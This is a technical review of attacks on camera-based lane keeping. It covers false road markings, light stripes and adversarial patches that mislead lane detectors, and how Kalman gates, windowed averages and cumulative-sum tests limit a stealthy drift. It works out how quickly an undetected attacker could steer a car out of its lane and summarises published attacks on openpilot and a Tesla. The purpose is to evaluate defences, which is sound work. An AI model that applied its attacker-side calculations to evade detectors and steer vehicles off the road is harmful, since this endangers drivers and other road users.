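### Why a false marking fits the prediction

Most of the theory about errors that stay within a filter's limits concerns injected data, where an attacker between the sensor and the software replaces each measurement with a chosen value. An attacker who uses a road marking has less control, because the marking cannot change from frame to frame or cancel the camera's noise. But the marking is fixed to the road, so it moves through the image exactly as a real line does.

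The offset changes with the car's speed and heading error in Schön, Eidehall and Gustafsson's motion model in *Lane departure detection for improved road geometry estimation*, as it does in the Kalman filter example. This holds for any line on the road, real or false, so a filter that has estimated the slant of a false lane also predicts that lane's sideways movement.

A filter can converge on a false lane direction within seconds. Suppose it tracks offset and direction, with an offset gain of 0.1 and the matching direction gain of a standard two-state filter. If both detected lines suddenly turn by 0.55°, the innovation grows to about 9.5 cm after 15 frames, so a gate of 0.26 or 0.3 m never rejects the measurements. After three seconds the innovation is almost zero. The filter is then predicting the false lane and would treat the real one as the outlier.

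The controller makes the error even harder to detect by steering the car to the centre of the false lane, which returns the measured offset to its normal value of zero. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* (Tadj, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulated factory. Detectors that predicted the next reading found moderate and slow attacks, but those that only checked individual readings missed them because the control loop kept the falsified readings within their normal range.

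### The drift a single-frame gate permits

In the worst case, the attacker knows the filter completely and holds every innovation exactly at the edge of the gate. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, call this a zero-alarm attack. Apart from noise, the error e in the estimate then develops as

eₖ₊₁ = F·eₖ + K·g

where K is the gain, g is the innovation at the edge of the gate, and F describes how an error develops from one frame to the next without new measurements. Murguia and Ruths use a chemical reactor as their example. Disturbances in it die out, so F is effectively below 1 and the error levels off. A car does not return to its lane by itself. For a filter that tracks only the offset, F is 1, and every frame adds another K·g:

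drift = gain × gate width × frame rate

Gate width here means the distance from the prediction to one edge. With the innovation spread of 0.1 m used earlier, a gate at three standard deviations is 0.3 m wide and rejects about one good frame in 370. This gate permits a drift of 0.1 × 0.3 m × 20 per second, or 0.6 m/s, which covers the 0.735 m departure margin in 1.2 seconds. The 0.26 m gate from the earlier example permits 0.52 m/s, which covers the margin in 1.4 seconds. Both times are well below the driver's 2.5 seconds.

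A painted lane would have to start 0.3 m to one side of the real lane and then slant away from it by 1.1° to produce this drift. If the painted lane slants away without the initial offset, the estimate lags behind it and takes 1.7 seconds to cover the margin.

Camera noise makes the attack slower still. When a false line lies at the edge of the gate, noise pushes about half its frames outside. The estimate drifts fastest when the innovation averages about 0.21 m. The gate then rejects 18% of frames, and the estimate drifts at up to 0.29 m/s, assuming the gain and gate stay fixed. At that rate, the car reaches its lane line in 2.5 seconds, the same as the driver's reaction time. The formula therefore gives an upper bound that an attacker can reach by injecting data but probably not by painting false lines.

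The remaining error also depends on what the software does with a frame that fails the test. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, point out that an attacker can trigger alarms as often as ordinary noise does, so that they look like false alarms. Unless the system has another detector, such an attack can cause arbitrarily large errors. This applies to a monitor that raises an alarm but still passes the measurement on, whereas a gate that discards the measurement prevents a rare, very large value from moving the estimate.

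### Testing the average innovation

A steady pull to one side is hard to detect in a single frame but easy to detect over many. Ordinary innovations scatter to both sides and mostly cancel. If they are independent, the average of N innovations has a spread of only

√S/√N

Averaging over 20 frames, or one second, reduces the spread from 10 cm to 2.2 cm. A test at the same three-sigma level then rejects any average above 6.7 cm. The permitted drift falls to 0.1 × 0.067 m × 20 per second, or 0.13 m/s, and the time to the lane line rises to 5.5 seconds, more than twice the driver's reaction time. The only added requirement is storing 20 numbers.

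The test limits the total innovation to 1.34 m in any 20 frames, so the attacker could use all of that in the first five, send exactly what the filter predicts for the next 15, and repeat. The car would then reach its line only slightly sooner, after 5.1 seconds instead of 5.5.

The test has to keep the sign of each innovation. Tunga and colleagues add up the squared innovations, d², over a window, which discards the sign. In their reactor simulation, with three sensors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the average d² that an attacker can sustain falls from 7.8 for a single frame to 5.3 for a window of four frames and 3.6 for 50. It never falls below 3, because ordinary noise in three sensors already produces an average d² of 3.

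For a single quantity the floor is 1, so the attacker can always sustain an innovation of one standard deviation. In the worked case, a 20-frame test on squared innovations permits 0.29 m/s and 2.5 seconds at the same false-alarm rate per test. Even an infinitely long window would permit 0.2 m/s and 3.7 seconds. The average of signed innovations has no such floor.

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds tests for whether the innovations look random. An attacker who wants to avoid alarms can then no longer give every innovation the same sign. The best remaining option is to make the innovations as large as the gate allows in as many frames as possible, and to keep those in the other frames close to zero with the opposite sign.

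A simple version would count how many of the last 20 innovations have the same sign. At roughly the same false-alarm rate, up to 16 may have the same sign, which permits 0.48 m/s and 1.5 seconds. This is much weaker than testing the average, but the designer doesn't need to know how noisy the camera is.

### How much the assumptions matter

The 5.5-second result assumes independent errors and a filter that tracks only the offset. It also assumes the car follows the estimate without delay, which makes the times somewhat too short. The table changes one setting at a time.

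| Change | Single-frame gate | Average over 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 m/s, 1.2 s | 0.13 m/s, 5.5 s |
| Gain or innovation spread doubled | 1.20 m/s, 0.6 s | 0.27 m/s, 2.7 s |
| Average over 10 frames instead | – | 0.19 m/s, 3.9 s |
| Average over 50 frames instead | – | 0.08 m/s, 8.7 s |
| Correlation of 0.5 between consecutive frames | 0.60 m/s, 1.2 s | 0.22 m/s, 3.3 s |
| Correlation of 0.8 between consecutive frames | 0.60 m/s, 1.2 s | 0.36 m/s, 2.1 s |
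| Local lane with a margin of 0.285 m | 0.60 m/s, 0.5 s | 0.13 m/s, 2.1 s |
| Filter also tracks direction | Growing drift, 0.9 s | Growing drift, 2.4 s |

Errors are correlated across frames because a worn stretch of paint or a low sun affects many frames in the same way. The average of 20 correlated frames scatters more than the average of 20 independent ones, so the designer has to raise the threshold to avoid extra false alarms. With a correlation of about 0.7, the time falls to 2.5 seconds. A designer could measure this correlation on recorded drives before choosing the window.

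The last row gives the most serious objection to the 5.5-second figure. The average test does not work well with an offset-only filter at motorway speed, and neither does a tight gate. The test would raise an alarm whenever the car drifted faster than 0.13 m/s, which is below the 0.2 m/s at which Euro NCAP's test drifts start. A usable test needs a filter that also tracks direction.

In such a filter, a one-sided innovation shifts both the offset and the direction. The direction error then adds to the offset in every later frame, so the error grows roughly with the square of time. With the average test, an attacker who can inject data needs 2.4 seconds, or 2.1 seconds if they concentrate the allowance in short bursts.

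A marking on the road takes longer to bring the car to its lane line. A smooth false bend that keeps the innovation at 6.7 cm has a radius of about 6,600 m, and the car reaches the line in 3.2 seconds. No reasonable curvature limit would reject a bend that gentle. If the filter also tracks curvature, its estimate adapts to the bend and the innovations fade. In a realistic filter, the average test therefore roughly doubles or triples the time available, but this is still little more than the driver's reaction time.

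Tracking more quantities therefore makes it easier for the filter to converge on a false lane, though low process noise for direction and curvature slows this.

### Cumulative-sum tests

The window length is an awkward choice. A short window misses slow drifts, and a long one takes time to react. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a fixed window by adding up the innovations and subtracting a small amount, the bias b, in every frame:

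Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + νₖ − b)

The test raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of ν reversed, detects drifts in the opposite direction. Under normal conditions the bias b keeps pulling the sum back to zero, while a steady innovation above b makes it grow until the alarm is raised. With h set to zero, the test becomes a single-frame gate of width b. With a small b and a large h, it behaves more like a long window.

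After n frames without an alarm, the innovations sum to at most h + nb. For an offset-only filter, this moves the estimate by at most K(h + nb). The attacker can therefore shift the estimate by up to K·h once, and then by up to K·b per frame.

In the worked case, a bias of 5 cm and a threshold of 48 cm give one false alarm in about 370 frames, the same rate as the three-sigma gate. The reserve amounts to 4.8 cm and the later drift is 0.1 m/s, so the car takes 6.9 seconds to reach its lane line.

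One false alarm every 18.5 seconds is acceptable if the software only skips a frame, but not if it hands control to the driver. The next table therefore also shows thresholds for one false alarm an hour. These thresholds are for an offset-only filter and normally distributed errors, so real detectors would probably need higher ones.

| Test | One false alarm in 370 frames | One false alarm an hour |
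|---|---|---|
| Single-frame gate | 0.60 m/s, 1.2 s | 0.87 m/s, 0.8 s |
| Average over 20 frames | 0.13 m/s, 5.5 s | 0.19 m/s, 3.8 s |
| Cumulative sum | 0.10 m/s, 6.9 s | 0.10 m/s, 6.3 s |

The figures for the average treat each frame's test as independent. Consecutive averages share 19 of their 20 frames, so false alarms cluster, and the gap between clusters is longer than the table indicates. Even so, the cumulative sum is clearly better at low false-alarm rates. Making it less sensitive to noise requires a higher h, which increases the reserve without changing the drift.

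Murguia and Ruths use d² instead of signed innovations in their cumulative sum. The bias must then exceed the number of measured quantities, or the sum grows even without a fault. They recommend a value just above this minimum for the highest sensitivity, though small errors in the assumed noise can then make the sum drift upwards. No simple formula gives the matching threshold, so they approximate the sum by a chain of discrete states and calculate the average time until an alarm. Like the windowed test on squares, this version allows an innovation of about one standard deviation to persist indefinitely.

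Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues explain in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that detection rate is not a useful measure for such tests, because an attacker who knows the threshold always stays below it and is never detected. They instead compare tests by the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, plotted against the average time between false alarms. In their survey of earlier research, the vast majority of methods tested each measurement separately.

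Their water tank experiment resembles the lane problem because a water level, like a car's offset, does not return to normal by itself. The attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, and the tank would overflow once the gap reached 0.3 m. Across 20 undetected attacks, the single-measurement test prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

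Ruths is an author of all three studies, so they are not fully independent evidence. In Tadj's factory simulation, a cumulative sum also limited a fully informed attacker better than a test on squares did. Detection weakened as sensor noise and errors in the process model increased.

Schön and colleagues used a cumulative sum test in a road tracker for a different purpose, to detect when a vehicle ahead leaves its lane. Their filter estimates the shape of the road partly from the vehicles ahead, so a lane change by one of them distorts the estimate. In 35 minutes of real traffic, the test detected 35 lane departures, missed three and raised 27 false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from sharp bends, where the filter's assumptions fit poorly.

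A false alarm every 78 seconds was acceptable because each one only made the filter trust one vehicle a little less for a while. That rate would be far too high if each alarm triggered a handover. The paper suggests that using signed errors might avoid some false alarms from drivers who wobble within their lane.

They also use the test to repair the estimate. They take the last time the sum was zero as a rough start time for the fault. The software stores recent measurements and estimates, so it can return to that time and rerun the filter with the corrected settings. Tadj's defence does the same after excluding the suspect sensor. A lane tracker could use this method to remove the roughly 13 cm of error that the average test lets through before its alarm. Coasting would then start from a lane estimate made before the false marking took effect.

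### All the checks in one table

The table uses the settings from the worked case and assumes that the car follows the estimate exactly. Times are to the lane line.

| Check | Excludes | Slows | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature limit of 500 m | Tighter bends and abrupt sideways shifts | False bends, to 0.89 s | Straight lanes that point the wrong way |
| Limit on curvature change between frames | Bends that start at full curvature | False bends, to 1.9 s | Straight lanes that point the wrong way |
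| Width of 2.7 to 4.5 m | One false line more than 0.9 m out of place | Nothing, but it limits the centre shift from one false line to 0.45 m | Two lines that move together; a line copied from a false one |
| Parallelism within 1° | One false line with a larger slant | Nothing | Two lines that turn together |
| Single-frame gate of 0.3 m | Larger jumps, until the gate widens or the tracker restarts | Steady drift, to 1.2 s | A false lane that the filter already predicts |
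| Average over 20 frames | A lasting one-sided innovation above 6.7 cm | Steady drift, to 5.5 s, or 2.4 s if the filter tracks direction | A false lane that the filter already predicts |
| All together | Impossible shapes, sudden jumps, and lane departures caused by one false line opposite a true one | Two lines that drift together, to between 2.4 and 5.5 s | Slower drifts, a plausible false lane adopted after a restart, and false straight lines at the start of a bend |

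The drift allowance does not cover the entry on false straight lines. Suppose the real lane starts to bend, but the camera stops detecting its lines and instead detects two false lines that continue straight. The filter was already predicting a straight road, so the innovations stay at zero.

None of the checks can slow this error, because the estimate stays fixed while the real lane moves. On a bend of 1,000 m radius, the 1.25 seconds calculated earlier still applies, or about 1.9 to 2.5 seconds if a transition curve leads into the bend. Detecting the error requires evidence other than the lane markings, such as a map, the road edge or the vehicles ahead.

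Tadj's results suggest how much independent evidence can help. A fully informed attacker who falsified an energy meter raised the factory's operating cost measure by 93% without being detected. A second meter on a separate connection limited the increase to about 15%. But when both meters shared a connection the attacker could reach, the second one made the damage worse. In lane keeping, a second camera that sees the same false paint is like a second meter on the same connection.

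### The Ohio State simulation

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), from Ohio State University, reports the most direct test of a residual monitor in a lane-keeping system. In its simulation, a car makes a single lane change during a 12-second run, and an attacker falsifies the lateral offset on its way to the steering controller for the last 9.6 seconds.

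The car moved up to 1.25 m away from its intended path, although the lane allowed only 0.9 m to each side. It stayed outside the lane for 9.21 seconds. Meanwhile, the reported offset followed the intended lane change and did not show the deviation.

Seven monitors checked the data. Five were neural networks for detecting unusual network messages, one checked only that messages kept arriving, and the seventh was a residual monitor that applies the d² test to each innovation. The researchers set every monitor to a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. During the attack, none raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples. The residual monitor raised an alarm on only 0.3%, less often than in normal driving, because the filter had incorporated the false offset into its estimate.

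An attacker with full knowledge of the vehicle model and the filter moved the car by 1.25 m, the same distance as an attacker who had only recordings of normal driving. Keeping the filter's settings secret would therefore have offered little protection in this case.

The residual monitor also performed poorly against cruder attacks. When the attacker replayed old measurements, the car ended up as much as 23 m off its path, but the monitor raised an alarm on only 8% of the samples. When the attacker froze the offset at one value, the car was up to 64 m off and the monitor raised an alarm on 4.6% of them. The neural networks detected these two attacks in 61 to 79% of the samples. A car could still catch such attacks by responding to a short burst of alarms at the start, but the monitor's low alarm rates show how quickly innovations can return to normal while the car is far off its path.

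The simulation is limited evidence about road markings. It models a 380 kg vehicle travelling at 20 km/h and averages the results of only three runs with different random noise. The software takes a measurement every millisecond, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about ten false alarms a second, and a production system would need a much looser threshold for any single-sample test. The residual monitor tested each sample separately, so the study provides no evidence about averages or cumulative sums of the innovations.

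Most importantly, the attacker wrote to the vehicle's internal network and could choose a new value for each sample. Someone painting false markings cannot do this, so the 1.25 m figure does not apply to them. The network attack was harder in another way, because it falsified only the offset, and the correct heading and yaw rate could have revealed a contradiction. A false marking changes the measured offset and heading together, as the motion model predicts, so a joint test would probably find even less to reject.

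Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026) reach a similar conclusion about filters in speed control but are more optimistic about separate detectors. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* shows that a Kalman filter tolerates false speed readings only up to a certain size, and describes such filters as less robust to gradual falsification than to random noise. It proposes a learned intrusion detector that triggers emergency braking. The proof that this helps prevent collisions assumes that the detector is accurate and fast enough, a condition the five learned detectors at Ohio State did not meet against an attack designed to look normal.

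## What attack experiments show about the checks

The drift rates and times so far are calculations. Experiments with false markings are harder to interpret because most of them tested systems with few or no plausibility checks. They show how a false marking changes the lane estimate, and that change often indicates which check would have reacted. Only one experiment measured how often a tracking filter kept a false line out.

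### Kalman tracking against false lines made of light

The 2026 version of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tested defences against an attack that uses bright stripes inside a shadow to fool three neural lane detectors. It measured how often each defence stopped the software from accepting a stripe as a lane line. Kalman tracking over several frames prevented 58.5 to 68.0% of these acceptances, depending on the detector. The other defences altered the image before detection, and all did worse.

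| Defence | Share of working false lines stopped |
|---|---|
| Kalman tracking over several frames | 58.5–68.0% |
| JPEG compression, harshest setting | 39–45% |
| JPEG compression, settings usable for driving | mostly under 25% |
| Fewer brightness levels per colour | about 10–18% |
| Added noise or blur | close to 0 |

The researchers used only frames in which the stripe had already fooled the detector being tested. The percentages are therefore shares of successful attacks, 32.0 to 41.5% of which also got past the Kalman filter. This selection is reasonable for comparing defences, but it leaves out ordinary driving. The researchers do not report how often the filter rejected a real line, and a filter that rejected every new line would have stopped every attack.

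In an older study, Sato and colleagues tested five image-based defences against their road patch and measured whether the car still drove normally with each one. All five could stop attacks at strong settings, but at settings that left normal driving unharmed, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases.

The shadow study also does not report its filter settings (the tracked quantities, the noise values and the gate, if there was one) or how many frames each stripe lasted. A filter without a gate follows a 1 m jump past the departure margin in 13 frames, while a gated filter can reject the jump for seconds. A 68% result could come from a good gate, or from a slow filter and short sequences.

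The researchers searched for stripes that all three detectors would mistake for lane lines. They did not use the filter in the search, so the stripes that passed it did so by chance.

In another experiment, the researchers evened out the brightness inside stripes that had caused false detections, but left the stripes' shape and position unchanged. This removed 84.4 to 99.3% of the false detections, whereas the same treatment of a similar piece of ordinary road removed only 1.5 to 18.1%. This shows that the detectors were responding to local contrast, which no geometric check measures. The treatment is not a usable defence, because the researchers already knew where the stripes were.

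### One false line or two

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* also tested whether the stripes could steer a car. In simulated drives with openpilot 0.9.5, a single false line never caused an accident, even when the software detected it as a lane marking. The car drove between the false line and a real line or kerb, then returned to its original lane. Two parallel false lines made the car leave the real lane. The attack had an average success rate of 93% over three scenarios with the longest pair tested, 35 m.

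This agrees with the width calculation, in which one true line limits the shift of the lane centre and two false lines remove the limit. But it is not evidence that a width check caused the recovery, because the study does not identify which part of openpilot brought the car back. A neural network may have given more weight to the real markings once they came closer.

The physical tests show more about how the false lines take over. On a miniature road and again with a Honda Civic, openpilot first accepted one false line and paired it with a real one, and only later accepted the second false line. In the Civic test, the reported distances imply that the estimated lane width changed by more than half a metre when the first false line was accepted. A check that compared the width with its value over the previous few seconds, using the earlier 0.5 m tolerance, might have rejected that line before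 openpilot accepted the second.

A fixed minimum width of 2.7 m would have been useless in that test because it would have rejected the real lane as well as the false one. The researchers had to work in a small private area, where their two real lines were only 1.6 m apart, less than the width of the car. The false lines both came from openings in a canopy 1.2 m wide, so they were probably even closer together. The car's collision with the cardboard barriers shows that the stripes can work outdoors, but it gives little evidence about a motorway lane of normal width.

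Drivers may not notice such an attack either. The researchers showed 60 people videos of simulated drives and asked them to press a key whenever something looked abnormal. Viewers did not react to the stripes in 80% of the attack trials on a dry road and 85% on a wet one. They also did not react in 86% of the dry-road trials without stripes, so the stripes hardly increased how often they pressed the key. The simulated car was moving at 10 km/h or less, which gave viewers far more time to react than a motorway driver would have.

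### Road patches and drawn lines

The 2021 experiments by Sato and colleagues no longer apply to openpilot, but they remain the most detailed record of how a false marking affects a system that steers by lane lines. The researchers took 40 short recordings of real drives, half on motorways and half on local roads, and simulated one attack to the left and one to the right in each. An attack succeeded if the car moved by the departure margin within 2.5 seconds.

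They compared their optimised patch with two simpler attacks confined to the same area of road. One was a patch optimised for a single camera frame. The other was a straight white line, placed in the most successful of the many positions they tried.

| Attack | 12 m long | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 66.25% | 82.50% | 90.75% | 100% |
| Patch optimised for one frame | 0% | 8.75% | 21.25% | 50.00% |
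| Straight drawn line | 2.50% | 13.75% | 31.25% | 53.75% |

Length matters for all three, as the steering limit would suggest. At the speed of the worked case, a car that starts 7 m before the marked area, as in these tests, passes the end of a 12 m area after about 12 frames and a 36 m area after about 28. A tracker that rejects a new line for 20 frames before adopting it would still be rejecting the line when the car left the short area, but would adopt it before the car left the long one. On a real road the tracker would have less margin, because the camera would detect the marking from farther away and the frame count would start earlier.

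A false marking must also stay convincing as the car moves. Unlike the single-frame patch, the optimised patch accounted for the car's changing position. At 12 m, this difference alone raised the success rate from zero to 66.25%. A tracking filter tests consistency over time, so it would probably stop many single-frame attacks. It would have much less effect on a patch that produces a steady, gradually developing error.

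Of the three attacks, the drawn line is the most like an ordinary false marking. With the real lines still visible, it succeeded in 2 of 80 cases at 12 m and 43 of 80 at 36 m. A 4.5 m width limit would protect a 3.6 m lane against such a line, but not a 2.7 m local lane. The published rates combine both kinds of road, so it is unclear how many of the 43 successes the limit would have prevented.

### How sharply the patches bent the lane

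The optimised patch works differently from a drawn line. In a test with a printed 1:12-scale road and a real openpilot camera, both detected lines lay on the real ones until Sato and colleagues added the patch, which made both bend to the left. The steering command changed from 0.9° right to 24.5° left, and it stayed between 20° and 25° left in 12 lighting conditions. Because the lines moved together, width and parallelism checks would probably not have flagged them.

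A curvature limit might have caught the attack. If the 24.5° is the steering wheel angle, a car with a typical steering ratio of 16 to 1 and a wheelbase of 2.7 m would follow a bend of about 100 m radius, which is tighter than the 500 m minimum in the worked case.

The attack times support the same conclusion. Successful patches took 0.887 seconds on average at the researchers' default setting. If this average also holds for the motorway recordings, the car needed a mean sideways acceleration of about 1.9 m/s², which at 105 km/h corresponds to a curve radius of about 450 m. The steering angle has to build up from zero, so the detected lane must have bent more sharply than that. However, the average includes local roads, where the car has a shorter distance to move, so motorway attacks may have been slower and gentler.

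A motorway curvature limit would therefore probably have rejected many of these particular estimates, but it offers weaker protection than this suggests. The researchers optimised their patches to bend the path as much as possible because nothing in the software penalised an impossible bend. The attacks took less than one second of the 2.5 available. If the car perfectly follows a false bend exactly at the 500 m limit, it still reaches the lane line in 0.89 seconds, so a patch restricted to bends within the limit would have had time to spare, even with some steering lag. Nobody has measured whether a patch can produce such a gentle, controlled bend as reliably as a sharp one.

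The same study tested the stages after the detector in a real car. The researchers recorded the detector's output during a simulated attack and fed it into openpilot in a Toyota Camry travelling at about 45 km/h, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Curve fitting, path planning and the steering limit did not prevent the collisions.

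The car's other safety systems did not help much. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane estimate as the steering, so it compared the car's position with the false lane. The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic braking never activated.

### Detectors that can only draw smooth curves

A stiff curve model limits how far a few false points can bend a line. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* offers some indirect evidence that this helps. The researchers connected four types of detector to openpilot's steering software and simulated 40 attacks on each type, using motorway recordings. Each detector processes every image separately, and the software steered toward the midpoint between the two detected lines. One of the detectors, PolyLaneNet, outputs the coefficients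 of a polynomial.

The table shows how often an attack moved the car past the departure margin in the intended direction. The last column shows how often the car strayed that far from the human driver's path without any attack.

| What the detector outputs | Patch, detector known | Patch, detector unknown | Drawn line | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 48% | 25% | 30% | 5% |
| A label for every pixel | 78% | 43% | 58% | 30% |
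| One position per image row | 75% | 50% | 83% | 25% |
| Offsets from straight template lines | 78% | 53% | 90% | 20% |

The attacks misled the polynomial detector least in every column. But *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* notes that this detector is biased towards straight lines because most of its training examples were straight. Motorways are mostly straight too, so the bias will help it resist false bends there, but may also make it miss a real one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the detector's resistance comes from its stiff curve and how much from this bias.

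The polynomial detector was also less resistant to drawn lines than it first appeared. With a departure in either direction counted as a success, lines tuned on the polynomial detector itself worked in 48% of cases, while lines tuned on the template-based detector worked against it in 90%. The first search had failed to find the lines that the second one found. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attacker searched badly, which may also explain a published defence's good score.

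The study also found that the usual accuracy score, the share of line points within 20 pixels of the truth, is a misleading way to rank detectors. The template-based detector scored highest on ordinary images, at 94%, and the polynomial one lowest, at 72%, but the order reversed in the driving simulation. A line parallel to the real one but 25 pixels to the side scores badly and barely affects the steering, while a line that starts correctly and then bends away can score better and lead the car off course.

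The Kalman result also calls for caution because the shadow study counted accepted false lines and did not measure how far the car moved sideways. A filter that accepted a false line after a long delay would count as a failure even if the car never left its lane. A false line accepted close to the real one could be harmless or harmful, depending on the position of the other lane line.

In *WIP*, a 2022 workshop version of the same work, Sato and Chen suggest that the pixel-based detector may have learned that lane lines are roughly parallel. That would be a kind of parallelism check, but with no stated tolerance that an engineer could inspect or adjust. They also point out that the Tesla Model S and openpilot used the two types of detector that best resisted drawn lines, and they think this was deliberate. At the time, they had not seen any production system with a defence designed for such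 attacks.

### A Tesla at a crossroads

Only a few researchers have tested false markings on a production car using its own lane-keeping system. According to Sato and colleagues, a 2019 report by the Chinese technology company Tencent described white stickers that made Tesla's Autopilot follow false lane lines on a stretch of road that had no real ones. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a 2021 paper by Jing, Tang and colleagues, some of them from Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes a test of this kind in detail, using a Tesla Model S with software from 2018.

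The researchers put small markings on the road at a crossroads, where the lane lines stopped, as they usually do at junctions. As the car approached at about 40 km/h, steering itself, the detector identified the markings as a clear lane line. The car swerved along this line and ended up 5.1 m from its correct path, in the lane for oncoming traffic.

The paper reports that the car moved the 5.1 m sideways in 0.918 seconds, less than a driver's reaction time. That seems too fast, because a car that starts out straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to move so far in that time, which is more than ordinary tyres can supply. At 3 m/s², a firm but realistic value, the move would take 1.8 seconds. The driver would still have had little time to react, since the car would leave its lane long before it had moved 5 m.

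In the recorded lane images, the software used the line in the middle of the road as the left edge of its lane before the junction and as the right edge during the swerve. If that change had happened in a single frame, the lane centre would have jumped by about a lane's width, and any gate discussed earlier would have rejected the new estimate. But the car had already begun to swerve by then, so the estimate may have shifted in smaller steps. Jing and colleagues do not report the estimate frame by frame.

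A junction is also the worst place for a tracking filter, because there are no lines to measure, so the filter coasts and its gate widens. A junction 25 m across takes 2.3 seconds to cross at 40 km/h, or 45 frames, far longer than the ten rejected frames after which ELAS adopts a new line. Sato and Chen object that crossroads without lane lines are generally outside the conditions for which lane-centring systems are designed. Their objection does limit what the test shows about motorways, but the result is still relevant because long gaps in worn or covered markings put a tracker in a similar position.

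Jing and colleagues propose several defences, including two plausibility checks, neither of which they tested. The software could reject lane lines that are much smaller than normal or that turn too sharply. In either case, it could also warn the driver and hand over control.

The size check would have to use the image. The detector in the attack tests turned a small marking into an obvious lane line, so a check on the finished line would not detect that the marking was too small. The check would need to measure how much paint lies under the line, as ELAS does. Software that receives only polynomial coefficients from a ready-made camera cannot do this. Worn markings would also fail the check.

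The sharpness check limits curvature. At a crossroads this limit would have to be very loose, because real paths there have turning radii of a few tens of metres.

Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the markings could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

### Why learned memory is not a gate

Sato and colleagues attacked an openpilot network that carried information from frame to frame, and their 36 m patches still succeeded in every case. They also compared three versions of the network. The patches succeeded in 100% of cases against the oldest, which had a simple recurrent layer, and in 100% and 90% against two newer versions with a gated recurrent unit, which is meant to make better use of older frames. The unit's gates are learned weights that mix old and new features, with no fixed threshold beyond which a new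 image has no effect.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA-Lane*, explain what can go wrong in such a memory. Their detector uses a state space model, in which the memory h after frame t is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where xₜ stands for the features of the new image, Aₜ determines how much of the old memory remains and Bₜ how much of the new image enters it. If a lorry hides the lane, the features of the lorry enter the memory too. Later frames then reuse them, even after the lorry has gone. The researchers call this state contamination.

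A plain Kalman filter for the lateral offset has the same form, with the gain K in place of B and 1 − K in place of A. A gate adds a separate test that can set K to zero. A learned memory has no such test unless somebody builds it in. Training could make it discount unusual features, but only kinds that were common in the training data.

Suppose a memory keeps 90% of its content from one frame to the next, and a false marking adds one unit of error in each of 20 frames. The stored error grows to 8.8 units, and 3.1 units remain ten frames after the marking has gone. Zhang and colleagues derive a general bound of this kind, assuming that the memory fades and that the disturbance does not change A and B.

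The proposed remedy is to multiply the new features by 1 − m before they enter the memory, where m is the estimated probability that an obstacle covers that part of the image. A second weight limits how much of the covered image the network mixes back in. If m is 0.9 throughout the 20 frames, the stored error in the example peaks at 0.88 units instead of 8.8.

One experiment tested the protective weights by disturbing the stored memory along the edges of obstacles. It measured the missing rate, which rises when the detector loses real lane lines over consecutive frames. The disturbance raised the missing rate from 0.162 to 0.182 with the weights and from 0.236 to 0.367 without them, an increase 6.6 times as large. The exact outline of the obstacles mattered little, since erasing a fifth of the obstacle pixels had almost no effect on accuracy.

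This is good evidence that errors persist in a learned memory and that controlling what enters it helps, but it is not evidence about false markings. The value of m comes from a separate network that finds obstacles. Paint or light on an open road is not an obstacle, so m would be close to zero and a false line would enter the memory at full strength. Zhang and colleagues also use the previous frame's detected lanes to guide the search for missing ones, which helps behind a lorry but could prolong a false lane after its marking has ended.

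A Kalman-style gate would have to depend on disagreement with the predicted lane instead of on the presence of an obstacle. It could test the lane lines the network outputs, but by then the false features are already in the network's memory, so rejecting one frame's output does not stop them from affecting the next.

### Attackers who adapt

The best data on how well a check works when attackers adapt to it come from *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, which tests a learned classifier that labels lane lines as real or fake. When set to reject about 5% of real lines, the classifier caught 96% of the false lines an attacker created by slightly altering the whole image. It caught 90% when the attacker also tried to fool the classifier.

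Unlike the shadow study, this one reports how the result depends on the number of real lines lost:

| Real lines rejected | False lines missed, attacker ignores the check | False lines missed, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% |

At 20 frames a second and two lines per frame, rejecting 5% of real lines means two false alarms a second. A tracking filter can bridge these if they are scattered, but the software could not hand control to the driver each time. Rejecting 1% still causes a false alarm every 2.5 seconds, and an adapting attacker then gets half of the false lines through. The headline figure of 90% therefore depends on a setting that needs a tolerant tracker.

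The attack in the table alters every pixel of the camera image, which nobody can do with paint. The check caught about 98% of attacks that used small, strongly altered patches. That figure somewhat overstates the check's effectiveness, because in the tests with a fixed-size patch, the researchers gave it the line that the attacker intended instead of the one that the detector reported. Most of the intended line ran over untouched road, so a classifier should easily recognise it as fake. The researchers did not test a line with real paint or a bright stripe along its whole length, which is the case that matters most for false markings.

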